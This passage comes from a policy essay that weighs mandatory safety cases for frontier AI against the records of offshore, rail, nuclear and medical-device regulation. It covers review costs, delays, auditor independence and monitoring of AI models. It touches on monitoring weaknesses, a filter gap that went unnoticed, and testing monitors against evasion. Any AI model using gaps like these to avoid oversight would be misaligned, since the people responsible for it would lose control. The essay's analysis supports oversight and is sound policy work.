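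The review was fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to stop its publication or cut any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues had read examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The following month, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Secrecy therefore limits outside scrutiny much as it did offshore, and it also keeps newcomers from learning from the arguments.

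A sound argument also depends on safeguards that keep working. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters for dangerous requests had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). HSE's inspectors found similar failures on platforms with accepted safety cases, but only by going offshore and testing the equipment.

### Writing the case during design

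On the railway, safety cases caused the longest delays when builders wrote them after designing the train. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticised AI developers for a similar habit. Research on AI safety cases has mostly focused on whether a finished model is safe to release. They pointed out that an aerospace engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and testing confirms only part of the argument, so a case written at the end risks becoming "paper safety".

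The lesson applies only partly to AI. A train builder knows roughly what the train will do before building it, but an AI developer discovers many of a model's abilities after training, as Lee and colleagues emphasised. A case written before training can't show that the model will lack a dangerous ability, but it can describe how the developer will isolate the model, which tests the developer will run during training, and which results will lead it to stop. The developer could add the test results to the case as they came in, which would leave the regulator with fewer new questions at the end.

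An AI developer would also save most of the cost of its largest training run if it learned of an objection before the run began.

### Criteria that nobody can yet measure

Clear criteria shortened the FDA's reviews of new devices, and a lack of them delayed British trains. For AI, a regulator could set a numerical target like the one in Buhl and colleagues' example, but nobody could use experience to check whether a model met it. With one model in use, the regulator would need about 30 million years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below one in ten million.

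ALARP would be just as hard to apply. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If that chance is one in a million a year, the safeguard is worth $500,000 a year. If the chance is one in a thousand, it's worth $500 million. Experts can easily disagree by that much about the risk from AI, so a regulator and a developer could both reason carefully and still disagree about whether ALARP requires the safeguard.

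Criteria based on tests would be easier to use, but tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's best tests of whether models can automate research are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. If people with extensive access can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator would struggle to make release depend on that threshold alone.

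A regulator could still publish clear criteria for the evidence itself. For example, it could require a developer to test its monitoring against people trying to evade it, and to report every failure. That wouldn't prove the model was safe, but the developer would at least know what to submit.

### Who would read the safety cases?

A shortage of assessors delayed high-rise building in England, and the United States had too few inspectors to copy Britain's offshore regime. Reviewing AI safety arguments also takes much skilled work. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, received 110 extra pages when it reviewed one part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

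If each safety case had three such parts, each part took a separate team two months, and a developer released a major model every two months, that developer would keep three teams busy all year. Six such developers would need 18 teams. METR's most deeply involved team at Anthropic has six people.

Developers could pay for the reviews, as offshore companies do, and a few weeks' fees would be a small cost for a large developer. Finding enough independent experts would probably be harder, because developers employ many of the people qualified to do the work. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, close ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. A public regulator would solve the problem of authority but might have more trouble recruiting than METR.

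### When standards should rise

Expectations could keep rising in AI, as they did in British nuclear power, even if nobody found a new danger. If one large developer can stop its research models within 35 seconds, assessors might come to expect the same of every developer, including those with much less dangerous models.

But AI models become more capable with each generation, so stricter standards will often be justified. A regulator could avoid the nuclear industry's problem by tying each requirement to a particular ability and dropping it for models without that ability. It should also expect safeguards to change quickly. Feakins and colleagues criticised a proposal to turn successful AI safety arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases are supposed to leave developers free to find better methods.

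### Differences the older industries didn't face

An oil platform mainly endangers the people on it, and its owner loses an expensive asset if it explodes. A frontier model could harm people who have never used it, in countries where the developer has no office. The developer would bear only part of that loss, which strengthens the argument for outside control. A safety case for a frontier model is also harder to write, because the developer can't list every setting in which people will use the model.

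Developers also use their models internally before release, often giving them access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI says risk changes greatly when a model moves from isolated research to use by staff. It also says its framework for complying with California and EU law covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally. A mandate that applied only to public release might encourage a developer to keep its strongest model for its own staff.

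Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't recall the copies if the safety case turns out to be wrong, whereas a regulator can order an offshore platform to shut down. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do. For these models, the decision before release therefore matters more and later inspection matters less. A national mandate would also do little to constrain a foreign developer that published its model online.

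### Illustration: a $50 million safety case

If a safety case cost $50 million, including the tests behind it, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's heaviest duties, would spend 10% of its revenue on one case. The assumed cost lies between the averages that American medical device companies reported spending on FDA's requirements for Class II and Class III devices.

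Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the same case would cost less than 0.1% of that.

| Yearly revenue | One $50m case | Six $50m cases a year | One $1m case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% | 60% | 0.2% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 6% | 0.02% |
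| $68 billion | 0.07% | 0.4% | 0.001% |

The last column shows how much depends on the assumed cost. Offshore safety cases cost roughly £1 million each to write. If an AI developer has already done the necessary tests, a safety case adds little beyond the cost of writing it. The cost would approach $50 million only if the regulator demanded a lot of new evidence.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford. A developer with little revenue but billions of dollars from investors could easily pay for a safety case. A university group or a small company publishing an open-weight model might not be able to pay even $1 million.

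### Illustration: a seven-month wait

Anthropic published safety test results for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and introduced two more models in November. If a developer kept a similar pace, with a new model ready every two months, and acceptance delayed each one by seven months (about the average delay for new British trains), three more models would be ready before the first reached the public.

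If a developer finished a new model every two months and a regulator took seven months to review each one, the effect on customers would depend on whether the regulator had enough assessors to review several models at once. If it did, customers would get every model seven months late, but after the first gap they would still get a new one every two months. If it could review only one at a time, it would get through fewer than two models a year instead of six, and the developer would probably submit only its most important ones.

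Seven months is probably too pessimistic, because manufacturing problems accounted for much of the delay to trains. HSE allows about 90 days for a significant change to an offshore installation. The developer could also reuse most of its last safety case, or write one for a whole family of models with a margin for improvement, as Buhl and colleagues suggested. But even 90 days is long for frontier AI. OpenAI's pause after the September incident lasted less than two weeks, and the company described pausing as a competitive disadvantage.

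How much a developer loses from a delay depends on whether its rivals are delayed too. If every leading developer has to wait, none gains customers from another's delay, although foreign developers outside the regime might. Either way, users would lose some benefits and might have to keep using an older model that was easier to misuse, much as rail passengers had to keep riding in Mark 1 carriages.

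### The argument for a mandate

The record of the older industries gives little reason to expect innovation to collapse. Subsea wells and floating vessels spread quickly in the North Sea after safety cases became compulsory, and some smaller companies developed new fields, often with hired expertise. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that strict documentation rules helped innovation in aviation by reducing uncertainty about liability, but it does not measure this effect.

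Leading AI developers already do much of the work a safety case requires, but nobody has the power to reject a weak argument. METR could tell Anthropic that its February evidence was inadequate, but couldn't stop Anthropic from using the model. Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod crash showed that a safety case can miss fatal hazards when nobody seriously challenges it.

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors, which is why OpenAI wants shared limits. A common rule could reduce that disadvantage. It could also make the government less likely to halt the whole industry, as it did after Deepwater Horizon.

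### The argument against one

A regulator can't judge a safety case well if nobody knows what a good one looks like. It might reject almost everything, which would stop useful models. Or it might accept weak cases because the companies are important and the deadlines are short, which would give the public false confidence. Oil companies and train builders could at least draw on decades of engineering knowledge about how valves and brakes fail.

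Rogers's results for medical devices also support caution, because an AI mandate that required similarly expensive evidence could reduce research and keep new companies out. The few companies that already have large safety teams and experience with outside reviews would be best placed to survive it. OpenAI's support for mandatory rules is therefore weak evidence that they would not harm competition, though Lehane wants them to apply only to a handful of well-funded developers.

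Finally, the mandate might apply at the wrong stage. The July and September incidents happened during testing and training, so to prevent similar ones, a regulator would have to approve research as well as products. Requiring approval earlier could prevent more accidents, but it could also delay more research, including the experiments from which developers learn how to make models safer.

These objections are much weaker against a duty to write a safety case than against a duty to get it accepted. They are also weaker for the few most dangerous models, where extensive testing before release is more likely to be worthwhile, as it seems to be for heart stents.

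### Options short of acceptance

A revenue threshold would spare small companies, but revenue doesn't measure danger. A well-financed laboratory could train a very capable model before it had many customers. California's law partly deals with this by also using a threshold for computing power, although developers may find ways to get more capability from less computing power. If each safety case cost $50 million, a company just above the revenue threshold would still face the 10% burden in the illustration. A duty that grew gradually with a model's capabilities would avoid that jump in cost.

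Requiring AI developers to notify the regulator, but not to obtain its acceptance, would cause less delay. A developer could notify the regulator before a large training run, as offshore operators do with a new design, and again before giving staff access to the model. The regulator would learn about new methods before it had to make binding decisions about them, as HSE did from the trial safety case for the AH001. However, a determined company could ignore the regulator's comments. The government could reduce this problem by giving the regulator power to halt a particular training run or release if it found a serious danger.

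Outside audits would supply some of the missing expertise, and Illinois and the White House accord have already moved toward them. A yearly audit would miss most releases if models appeared every two months, so auditors would need continuous access. Anthropic has begun giving METR's team almost the same access as its own risk staff have. It can no longer veto what the team publishes, but it can still have certain kinds of confidential information removed, and it decides what qualifies.

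Who chooses and pays the auditor matters as much as access. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for similar work because the pooled or public fund it would prefer doesn't exist. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, who didn't prevent its errors. An auditor would be a stronger check if the government assigned it, the developer couldn't dismiss it, and it could report a serious objection to someone with the power to stop the release.
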